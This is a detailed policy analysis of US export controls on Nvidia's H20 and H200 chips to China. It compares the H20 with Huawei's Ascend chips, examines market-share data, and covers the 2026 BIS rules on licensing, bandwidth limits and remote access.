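A program for an AI chip contains small routines, called kernels, that control how the chip divides up a calculation and moves the data. Engineers tune kernels for one make of chip and have to rewrite and test them for another. In *H20 Back in the Chinese Market*, a commentary for the think tank ECIPE, Wu counts more than four million developers worldwide who use Nvidia's CUDA software, and expects their habits to make the H20 hard to replace in the short term. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, an analysis of the July 2025 reversal, calls CUDA far easier to deploy and maintain than CANN, Huawei's equivalent.

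CUDA probably ties developers to Nvidia more in training than in inference. Researchers who train models change their code constantly and keep needing new kernels. A company that serves a finished model needs a fairly small set, which a few specialists can write for all of its users. Huawei's engineers had DeepSeek-R1 running on Huawei chips within months of its release. Li reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) that by July 2026 Chinese chips had passed half of the Chinese market, while Nvidia still dominated the training of frontier models. The H20 is a poor training chip, so Nvidia sells it mainly for inference, where it is easiest for customers to switch away from CUDA.

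Huawei is also trying to make it easier for customers to leave Nvidia. Rhodium Group describes reports that Huawei is building software to translate CUDA-based models so that they run on its own chips. Huawei followed a similar plan with its phones, whose operating system ran Android apps until enough developers had written new ones, and then dropped Android in 2024. The technical obstacles are greater for AI chips, but the translation only needs to be good enough to keep customers while they rewrite their most important programs.

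Even a Chinese company that prefers CUDA has another reason to support Huawei besides the fear of another American cutoff. Rhodium Group points out that if the United States lets Nvidia sell better chips to China whenever Huawei improves, supporting Huawei helps the company get better Nvidia chips. A policy meant to reduce investment in Huawei could therefore encourage it.

### The H20 and Huawei's Ascend chips

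Huawei's main AI chips in 2025 were the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C, which joins two processor dies in one package. IFP wrote in April 2025 that the H20 was far more powerful at inference than any non-American chip on sale in China. The specifications support this claim for a comparison with the 910B when few users share a chip, but not for a comparison with the 910C in general.

| | H20 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C |
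|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (16-bit) | 148 teraflop/s | about 375 teraflop/s | 752 teraflop/s |
| Memory | 96 GB | 64 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | about 1.6 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s |
| DeepSeek-R1, tokens read per second | 2,060 | – | 6,690 |
| DeepSeek-R1, tokens written per second | 675 | – | 1,940 |

The 910C's figures come from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, whose tests ran on a system of 384 such chips. The 910B's figures are approximated as half of the 910C's, because Huawei has sold several versions. The H20's speeds come from Ant Group and are divided by eight to give the rate per chip.

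The 910C has five times the H20's computing power and 80 percent of its bandwidth. For a single user, the H20 should therefore generate text up to 25 percent faster. With the dense 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples, the 910C overtakes the H20 at about 46 simultaneous requests, by which point the H20 has already reached the limit of its computing power.

In the DeepSeek-R1 tests, the 910C was about three times as fast as the H20 at both reading and writing. Both tests used prompts of about 4,000 tokens and allowed less than 50 milliseconds per written token, so they are reasonably comparable. The comparison probably overstates the 910C's advantage somewhat, because Huawei engineers took part and the reading speed assumes that work is divided perfectly evenly among the chips. Even if the true advantage were half as large, the 910C would still be faster for a busy service.

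IFP reached the opposite conclusion by combining a report that the 910C has about 60 percent of an H100's inference performance with the claim that the H20 is 20 percent faster than an H100. Together, these would make the H20 twice as fast as the 910C. But in a busy service running DeepSeek's models, an H100 does about three times as much as an H20, so a 910C at 60 percent of an H100 would match 1.8 H20s. Wu puts the 910C at 60 to 80 percent of an H100, or up to 2.4 H20s.

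Huawei had thus already passed the H20 in much of the work companies bought it for. US limits kept Nvidia from selling China an equally powerful chip, because the 910C's total processing performance is about 12,000 and the lowest threshold for a chip of the H20's size is 2,400. Buyers still had good reasons to want the H20, since its software was mature, they already owned many H20s, and they could get it in large numbers.

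### Foreign availability

Under the definition in US export regulations that IFP quotes, foreign availability exists when an item of comparable quality is "available-in-fact" to a country from a non-US source, in quantities sufficient to make the US control ineffective. Chinese chips meet this test only if they are both good enough and available in large enough numbers.

Rhodium Group explains that the Biden administration gave this idea little weight. It set a limit on chip performance and meant to keep it, so that China would fall further behind as American chips improved. The Trump administration moved toward a sliding scale that allows sales of better chips as Huawei's improve. Under that approach, the argument for selling the H20 also supports selling the H200 once Huawei has caught up with the H20. Sacks used much the same argument in December 2025 to support the decision to allow H200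 sales.

Huawei's 910C nearly meets the standard of quality, though not for every use. Supplying enough chips is harder. Chinese companies had ordered about 1.33 million H20s by April 2025, and Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in all of 2025. Huawei's chips had about one and a half times the total computing power of the H20s on order if they were all 910Bs, but only half the total memory bandwidth even if they were all 910Cs.

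Huawei already had buyers for its chips, so to make the ban ineffective it would also have had to supply the companies that lost their H20s. It apparently could not, since the unofficial price of H200 servers in China tripled in a year and Chinese companies ordered millions of weaker Nvidia cards. IFP was therefore right that Huawei could not supply enough chips, although it underrated the 910C's quality.

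### Whether Huawei lacks customers or chips

The same shortage weakens the claim that H20 sales take business from Huawei. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, each additional H20 sold in China adds to the country's supply of chips without replacing a Huawei chip.

Huawei's chip output depends on processor dies from an advanced factory and high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies can make. American controls restrict both. IFP reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies from TSMC through shell companies, enough for about one million 910Cs, and had stockpiled a year's supply of memory before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024. IFP expected production to fall far short of demand once these stocks ran out.

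According to Rhodium Group, US government sources estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 chips in 2025, while others expected 700,000 or more with the help of the dies from TSMC. Huawei shipped 812,000 that year, although that count may include smaller models, and another 572,000 in the first half of 2026. The total of almost 1.4 million is more than the number of 910Cs that IFP thought the stockpiled dies could provide, so either many were single-die chips or Chinese factories made a good part of the dies.

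Sacks himself has described manufacturing as China's larger weakness. According to Benzinga, he thinks Nvidia is a "couple of years" ahead of Huawei in chip design, and that TSMC is even further ahead of SMIC, China's main contract chipmaker. If he is right, Huawei needs better factories more urgently than it needs more orders.

Demand can still matter to a company that sells everything it makes. Without the H20 as a competitor, Huawei can charge more for each chip and promise its suppliers larger orders in later years. Since a production line takes a year or more to build, lost H20 sales in 2025 would mainly affect how many chips Huawei can make in 2027 or later. Sales figures from 2025 and 2026 therefore provide little evidence about that effect.

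But customers aren't Huawei's only source of money for expansion. Wu considers China's advanced chipmaking "primarily state-driven" and expects the H20 to bring temporary relief but not change the industry's course. The state can pay for factories, steer public contracts to Chinese suppliers and restrict foreign chips, as it did with the H20 after July 2025. Rhodium Group notes that even before the American ban, Chinese energy-efficiency rules from 2024 technically barred new H20 installations, though companies kept buying the chip.

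State support for domestic chips has a drawback, because a Chinese company that has to use less convenient chips may develop its models more slowly. The best argument for selling the H20 is that an attractive American chip makes this drawback larger and gives Chinese companies a reason to resist official pressure. The H20 may have had some of this effect, but not enough to overcome that pressure. Rhodium Group had said that one weakness of the American plan was its assumption that Beijing would not intervene, and within weeks Chinese officials were discouraging purchases.

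Sacks acknowledged the problem in December 2025, four days after the president announced that he would allow H200 sales. "They're rejecting our chips", he said in an interview carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), and he thought this was because China wanted independence in semiconductors. He was no longer sure the approach would work.

### Whether Nvidia needs the revenue for research

The claim that Chinese sales pay for American research is weak in Nvidia's case. In the quarter to April 2025, the last with large H20 sales, the chip brought in $4.6 billion of the company's $44 billion in revenue. Nvidia returned $14.3 billion to shareholders that quarter, so it could have replaced all the H20 revenue and still returned over $9 billion.

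Nvidia has since grown without the Chinese market. For the quarter to October 2026, it reported $115.8 billion in revenue and $9.2 billion in operating expenses, which include research, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. It forecast $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter, assuming none from data-center processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A shortage of money is clearly not limiting Nvidia's research, but access to a market worth $50 billion would still be valuable and might justify some research that it would not otherwise do.

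The same revenue would matter more to Huawei than to Nvidia, because Huawei sells far fewer AI chips. Supporters of H20 sales therefore have a stronger argument when they cite the money kept from Huawei than when they cite the money earned by Nvidia.

### Factory capacity

IFP argues that Nvidia could use the H20's factory capacity to make better chips, such as H100s or next-generation B200s. It bases this argument on Huang's statements that manufacturing capacity was the real constraint on sales.

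An H20 uses the same kind of die as an H100, so each H20 made takes the place of one H100. A B200 needs two dies of about that size and twice the H20's memory, so the 1.33 million H20s on order would have used about as much silicon and memory as 665,000 B200s.

Nvidia rejected the charge in a statement in early September 2025. It said that selling H20s had no effect on its ability to supply other products, and that it had enough H100s and H200s to fill every order without delay. It said that cloud companies had rented out all of theirs, but that Nvidia could still deliver more.

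Prices partly support this answer. Two H20s sold for about $24,000, while Huang had put the price of one chip in the Blackwell family, which includes the B200, at $30,000 to $40,000. If factory capacity had been the only limit, Nvidia could have earned more by making B200s. However, it might have accepted the lower revenue to keep its position in China, as its critics feared.

The answer is also more convincing for 2025, when the H100 was already an older product, than for later years. But memory and foundry capacity were among the constraints discussed on Nvidia's call that November, according to VectorShift. By October 2026, Nvidia's commitments to suppliers had grown from $279 billion to $390 billion. With that much capacity reserved, Nvidia would probably have to make less of some other product to make a million more chips for China, unless its suppliers could expand in time.

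### Market shares since the ban

Huang said in 2026 that Nvidia had held about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). The market research firm IDC has since recorded a steep decline. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) and The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* give the figures for 2025, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives those for 2026.

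| Chips shipped in China | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million (55%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| Huawei | 812,000 (20%) | 572,000 (28%) |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 (7%) | about 140,000 (7%) |
| Cambricon | 116,000 (3%) | about 100,000 (5%) |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 (3%) | about 80,000 (4%) |
| All suppliers | about 4 million | about 2 million |

Most of the Nvidia chips in the table can't be H20s, so the table doesn't confirm Huang's warning that a ban would hand the market to Huawei, though it appears to. Chinese companies received about half a million H20s in 2025, less than a quarter of the 2.2 million Nvidia chips listed for that year, and almost none in 2026. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not specify which products make up Nvidia's 34 percent or whether they include the restricted B200 and B300. The table also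 counts a cheap card the same as a powerful chip, so it doesn't measure each company's share of computing power.

Nvidia's shipments in the first half of 2026 were 44 percent lower than a year earlier, a fall of about 530,000 chips. That is close to the number of H20s that had reached China in early 2025, so the loss of the H20 could explain most of the fall. Huawei's shipments rose over the same period from more than 300,000 to 572,000, an increase of at most 272,000. Huawei gained no more than about half as many sales as Nvidia lost, and it might have made those extra chips even if H20 sales had continued.

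These figures don't separate the effect of the American ban from that of China's own measures. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) attributes Nvidia's difficulties to US restrictions, Beijing's promotion of local chips and the need for Chinese import approval, but doesn't estimate how much of the decline each caused.

The timing of the American and Chinese restrictions makes it very difficult to separate their effects. The United States blocked the H20 by itself only from April to July 2025, and IDC's figure for the first half of 2025 also includes the months before the ban, when sales were high. By the time the first American licenses arrived in August, Beijing was already discouraging purchases. Chinese companies have not been able to buy H20s freely for any long period since April 2025, so nobody can observe how Huawei would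 have done against them.

The H200 offers a partial test. In 2026 Washington licensed many more H200s than Beijing let in, so the Chinese limits were clearly tighter, at least in the summer and fall. This doesn't settle the question for the earlier H20, since Beijing may have become stricter as Chinese chips improved.

The two governments' policies also influenced each other. Huang argues that export restrictions spurred Chinese innovation, and Rhodium Group agrees that the October 2022 controls greatly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance. If so, American policy indirectly caused some of the effects that seem to come from Beijing's policy. But China had set targets for making its own chips years before 2022, and it would probably have favored Huawei to some extent even without American restrictions on AI chips.

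Huawei's order books from 2024 and early 2025, when companies could still buy H20s freely, would be better evidence than market shares. If Huawei had finished chips it couldn't sell in those months, the H20 was taking its customers. If customers were already waiting for Huawei's chips, the H20 was mostly meeting demand that Huawei couldn't supply.

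## Whether a rule can restrict inference

The same chip can train a model or run it for customers, so an export rule can't separate the two uses by the hardware alone. It can instead limit something that inference needs, such as fast memory or large numbers of chips, or require buyers to promise how they will use the chips.

| Control | What it measures | What it catches | How buyers can avoid it |
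|---|---|---|---|
| Separately sold memory | Bandwidth per area of a memory stack | Parts for Chinese AI chips | Buying chips with the memory attached |
| Chips packaged with such memory | The kind of memory in the package | Nearly all large AI chips, including the H20 | Chips with other kinds of memory |
| Memory bandwidth | Gigabytes per second per chip | Chips that generate text quickly | More chips, each below the limit |
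| Quantity | Chips or total computing power shipped | Very large purchases | Smuggled or rented chips |
| Conditions on use | The buyer's identity and stated purpose | Known military users | False or outdated statements |
| Remote access | Computing power that a data center rents out | Large foreign clusters with Chinese customers | Several separate data centers |

### Memory sold alone and memory in a package

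In December 2024, BIS extended its controls on China to high-bandwidth memory. The controls cover any memory stack with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimeter of area, a limit that every stack then in production exceeded. Memory is a practical target because so few companies can make it. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, three companies control 97 percent of the industry, and a chipmaker stuck with an older generation of memory makes an inferior product however fast its processor is.

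The December control did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep shipping H20s. The roughly 400,000 it sold in the quarter to April 2025 contained about 38 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the same amount as 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. Huawei could not easily have reused this memory, because the factory bonds it into the package. But the companies that bought the H20s could use all of it for inference. The control therefore restricted Chinese chipmakers much more than Chinese users.

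BIS could close this gap by restricting every chip that contains such memory. That would cover the H20 regardless of its computing power, along with many weaker chips. Buyers could then use graphics cards with GDDR, a slower kind of memory that sits beside the processor on the circuit board. Three cards with a bandwidth of 1.4 TB/s each can together read slightly more data per second than one H20, although slower links between the cards would reduce that speed somewhat.

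### A limit on memory bandwidth

A bandwidth limit applies to any kind of memory and aims directly at the H20's main strength. BIS used bandwidth to identify chips in its April 2025 letter to Nvidia, but gave no figure except the H20's own performance. A group of senators from both parties proposed exact figures in December 2025. As Tom's Hardware's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act* reports, their bill would keep the 2023 limits on computing power and density and add three more. A chip that reached any one of them would count as advanced:

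| | Limit in the bill | H20, 96 GB | H20, 141 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 4,100 GB/s | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Link speed | 1,100 GB/s | 900 | 900 |
| Both together | 5,000 GB/s | 4,900 | 5,700 |

The sponsors evidently drew these limits around the original H20, which is only about 2 percent under two of them. The 141-gigabyte version would fail, although it computes no faster. This fits the summary from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2025), which defines advanced chips as those more powerful than the ones already licensed for countries such as China. The bill would have blocked improved versions of the H20 without banning the original. The April letter still required a license for the H20, which Tom's Hardware overlooks when it says Nvidia could continue to ship the chip without one.

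The SAFE Chips Act would require the Commerce Department to refuse licenses for advanced chips for at least 30 months. After that, the department could change the limits if a majority of the government's End-User Review Committee agreed and Congress received 30 days' notice. In June 2026, the bill was still at its first stop, the Senate Banking Committee, according to WTFVote's tracking page, *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025).

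Any fixed limit gives chipmakers a reason to redesign their chips to fit under it, as Nvidia did with the H20. After the April letter, Nvidia planned a version with less memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia readies cut-down HGX H20 GPU for China*, which cites Reuters. Buyers can also get around a limit by combining chips. If memory bandwidth were limited to 2,000 GB/s, one chip would need 35 milliseconds to read a 70-gigabyte model. Two chips, each holding half the model, would need 17.5 milliseconds, the same as one H20, plus the time they take to exchange results.

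No plausible bandwidth limit would entirely prevent someone from running a model. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 gigabytes of weights for each token, so generating 20 tokens per second for one user requires 740 GB/s. Split across eight chips, that is about 93 GB/s per chip, roughly the memory bandwidth of an ordinary desktop computer. A bandwidth limit mainly makes inference more expensive, because a service needs more chips and electricity to serve the same number of users. That could still matter in a country short of chips.

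The January 2026 rule defines DRAM bandwidth as the traffic between the processor and all dynamic memory (DRAM), inside or outside the package, unless it already counts as link traffic, so a designer gains nothing by moving the memory to another part of the board. But the definition omits static memory built into the processor, which is faster but holds far less. A chip that kept a model's weights there could have very little DRAM bandwidth and still generate text quickly, though a large model would need hundreds of such chips.

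### The rule of January 15, 2026

President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that the United States would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect. Chips qualify for case-by-case review if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s.

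The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's comparable MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just within the limit, and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The bandwidth limit only separates restricted chips that BIS may license from those it will normally refuse. A chip with the H20's computing power and 10,000 GB/s of bandwidth would fall outside category 3A090 and would need a license only if BIS sent its maker a letter like the one it sent Nvidia.

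To get case-by-case review, an exporter must make nine certifications, which together cover:

- **American supply:** Exports must not delay any American order for the company's advanced chips or divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- **Quantity:** Exports to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States.
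- **Users:** The chips must not serve military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and the recipient must screen its customers, including those who use the chips remotely.
- **Testing:** An independent American laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The rule's introduction measures the 50 percent cap in units, while the regulation itself measures it in TPP, but the two are equivalent for a single model because every unit has the same TPP. If 100 chips go to American customers, at most 50 may go to China, so Americans receive at least two thirds of the two countries' total. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the cap as somewhat less strict, ensuring that at least half of the product's supply serves the American market.

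The cap still allows very large sales. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* cites estimates that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s in the United States, which would allow one million for China. The Council calculates that that many H200s would increase the computing power China installs in 2026 by 250 percent, compared with Chinese chips alone. Because the cap applies to each product separately, another million H100s might qualify. The Council also warns that the same formula could allow sales of 2.5 million of Nvidia's newer GB300s.

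A cap on China's total computing power would close the gaps left by rules on individual products. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed one in August 2025, together with a performance limit that would move as technology advanced. To enforce the cap, officials would have to know how much computing power China already has. ChinaTalk estimates the total at 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, a range so wide that officials could easily be unsure whether China was above or below the cap.

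The conditions on use face a similar problem. The laboratory can check the speed and memory of a sample of chips from each batch, but it can't find out what the buyer will run. BIS may verify certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but it has no right to enter a data center in China. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the department will rarely be able to prove that a certification was knowingly false. The council also doubts that companies such as Tencent and Alibaba could reliably keep the Chinese military away from their chips.

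Its conclusion that the rule can't be both permissive and enforceable is persuasive for the conditions on use. It is less persuasive for limits on quantity, because Nvidia knows how many chips it has shipped and BIS can inspect the company's records.

One condition bars buyers that rent out their chips, and their customers, from transferring model weights trained on those chips to users not named in the license unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese developer from training a model on rented H200s and then publishing the weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek and Alibaba do with their models. The rule sets no comparable limit on how many queries the chips may process. It mentions inference only where it requires the data center to keep unauthorized users out of its rental services, for both training and inference.

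### The 25 percent payment

When Trump announced the H200 decision, he said the United States would receive 25 percent of the revenue. The government turned this into an import tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the president to restrict imports that threaten national security. The tariff took effect on the same day as the licensing rule.

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. If Nvidia shipped an H200 directly from Taiwan to China, BIS would still review the application under a presumption of denial. The chip must therefore enter the United States for testing, and Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) concludes that the exporter would presumably owe the tariff on entry. The tariff on a chip with a customs value of $30,000 is $7,500. Nvidia made $2.4 billion in licensed sales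 in the quarter to October 2026. If the chips' customs value equaled their sale price, the government would have received about $600 million.

Unlike the 15 percent share of H20 sales, the tariff rests on a statute, a published investigation and a presidential proclamation. But the proclamation exempts chips imported for American data centers, research, startups and several other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that are later re-exported, and a critic could call it an export tax in substance. The security argument is also awkward, because the government says importing these chips threatens the country but requires exporters to import them.

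The tariff doesn't restrict how anyone uses the chips. It also raises their price for Chinese buyers, which works slightly against the administration's aim of keeping those buyers on American technology.

### Where the H20 fits

The H20 probably does not qualify under the text of the rule, even though its TPP of 2,368 and bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s are far below both limits, and BIS wrote that the rule covers the H200 and its equivalents "as well as less advanced chips", which seems to include the H20. There are three reasons it probably does not qualify.

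One obstacle for the H20 is that Nvidia made it for China. In its summary of the rule, BIS requires a chip to have been commercially available in the United States when the rule appeared. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China* lists the same condition. Morgan Lewis takes it to exclude "bespoke designs solely for export", which describes the H20, although the firm doesn't name the chip. The regulation itself is less explicit, and requires only that the exporter report how many units it has shipped to American customers.

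The cap leads to the same result. It limits exports to China to 50 percent of American shipments since the product's launch, so if Nvidia has shipped no H20s to American customers, it can export none to China. The customer outside China that bought about $650 million of H20s in 2025 might have been American, but even that would hardly help Nvidia. If the regulation counts the 1.45 million H20s that China already has, Nvidia would need to have shipped at least 2.9 million in the United States before it could export more.

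The rule may also not cover the H20. Fenwick's *BIS Opens Door Increasing AI Chip Exports China* describes the rule as covering chips in category 3A090.a, and the H20 is too weak for that category. The chip needs a license only because of the April letter, under the separate rule on supercomputers.

If this reading is right, the H200 gets a more favorable standard of review than the H20, which has 15 percent of the H200's computing power. In practice, the difference may not matter much, because the government granted H20 licenses in 2025 without the new rule. BIS can also review an H20 application case by case if an unrestricted foreign chip performs the same function, and Huawei's 910C arguably does.

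### What the approvals show

In July 2026, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said his department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. Four months later, Representative Brian Mast used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish license records, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) announced. By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips in 21 applications, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell.

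A license permits an export but does not guarantee a sale, because the buyer may cancel, the exporter may choose not to ship, or Beijing may refuse to let the chips in. The entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Deliveries came later and were much smaller, and Nvidia had stopped them by November. The number approved is therefore good evidence of what Washington was willing to allow, but not of what China received.

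If all 879,868 chips were H200s, they would have about four times the arithmetic speed of China's entire stock of H20s but only 73 percent of its memory bandwidth. In 2026 Washington was willing to license a chip that is good at both training and inference, whereas the 2023 limits had let Nvidia sell China a good inference chip that was poor at training.

ABC News reported that the approved buyers included Tencent with 150,000 chips, Alibaba with 75,000, Baidu with 43,000 and the carmaker BYD with 4,000. The Pentagon lists all four as having ties to the Chinese military. Their approval shows how much the government relied on these companies' promises. It does not prove that BIS broke its own rule, because the export regulations define "military end user" separately from the Pentagon's list. The committee also said that Nvidia's applications involved "possible chip-smuggling fronts", but it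 did not substantiate this accusation in its announcement.

Mast had already proposed giving Congress a say in such licenses through his AI Overwatch Act, which would require the government to notify Congress of AI chip sales to adversaries, much as it does for arms sales. The draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). A bill that uses the H20 as a threshold needs to specify which capability it means, because a chip can be faster than the H20 at arithmetic but have less bandwidth.

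Mast's committee approved the bill on January 21, 2026, with support from both parties. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reported that by then the text also banned sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least two years. Both chambers would still have to pass the bill.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting one in Malaysia and sending its data there. BIS had long held that remote access to a chip is not by itself an export, so limits on shipments to China left this route open. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about one million H100s this way.

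The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against remote access in mid-November 2026. Chinese access to Nvidia's chips was already under close scrutiny. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and the US was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an export rule.

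The rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to any data center in the world if the exporter knows it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It doesn't redefine remote access as an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as a total TPP of 12 million. A data center owner that later starts renting out more than this to Chinese companies also needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export. BIS reviews applications case by case.

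The threshold corresponds to 757 H100s or H200s. At 40 percent utilization, that many chips could train a model like Tencent's Hunyuan-Large in about four and a half months. If a company split them between prefill and decode, and they ran at the speeds LMSYS measured for DeepSeek-V3, they could also handle about 680 requests per second with 4,096-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, enough for about 200,000 people who each ask a question every five minutes. A company under the limit could therefore run a fairly large chatbot service but could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

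Dividing the work among several data centers helps inference more than pre-training, because separate groups of chatbot servers can work without communicating with each other. BIS partly anticipated this by adding up the computing power of "linked" centers, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Centers might count as linked if a company automatically sends users to the least busy one, but might not if each center serves its own group of users.

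Even so, the threshold would be hard to avoid on a large scale. To rent as much computing power as ChinaTalk estimates, Chinese companies would need more than 1,350 centers, each just below the limit. They could instead hide their identity behind other companies, or use Chinese chips in their foreign data centers. To make diversion harder, BIS also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to companies with American headquarters or parents that meet reporting requirements.

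*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), first describes the aim as keeping companies based in China and other "countries of concern" from training advanced models, but later refers to the "training or running" of such models. The text therefore covers inference, with an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that an online shop or social network shows its users. Running these systems is also inference, but BIS exempts it because it sees less of a security threat in that use, not because the chips are different.

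Restricting inference by use is probably the most precise approach, since it can allow harmless uses and forbid dangerous ones. It is also hard to supervise, because the same chips can run a recommender system one hour and generate rollouts for reinforcement learning the next. The data center's operator would have to monitor what customers run, and BIS would have to trust the operator.

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and its results are not yet visible. Data centers that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, to continue. The day after the rule took effect, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further limits on older Nvidia chips were necessary. China's Commerce Ministry had warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

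The H20 appears to fall outside this rule as well. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers chips in categories 3A090 and 4A090, and the H20's computing power is just too low for 3A090. The April letter covers sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, but not to a Malaysian company that buys H20s for its own data center and rents them out. Such a company could apparently rent any number of H20s to Chinese customers without a license, but it would need to find a supplier because Nvidia stopped work on the chip in 2025.
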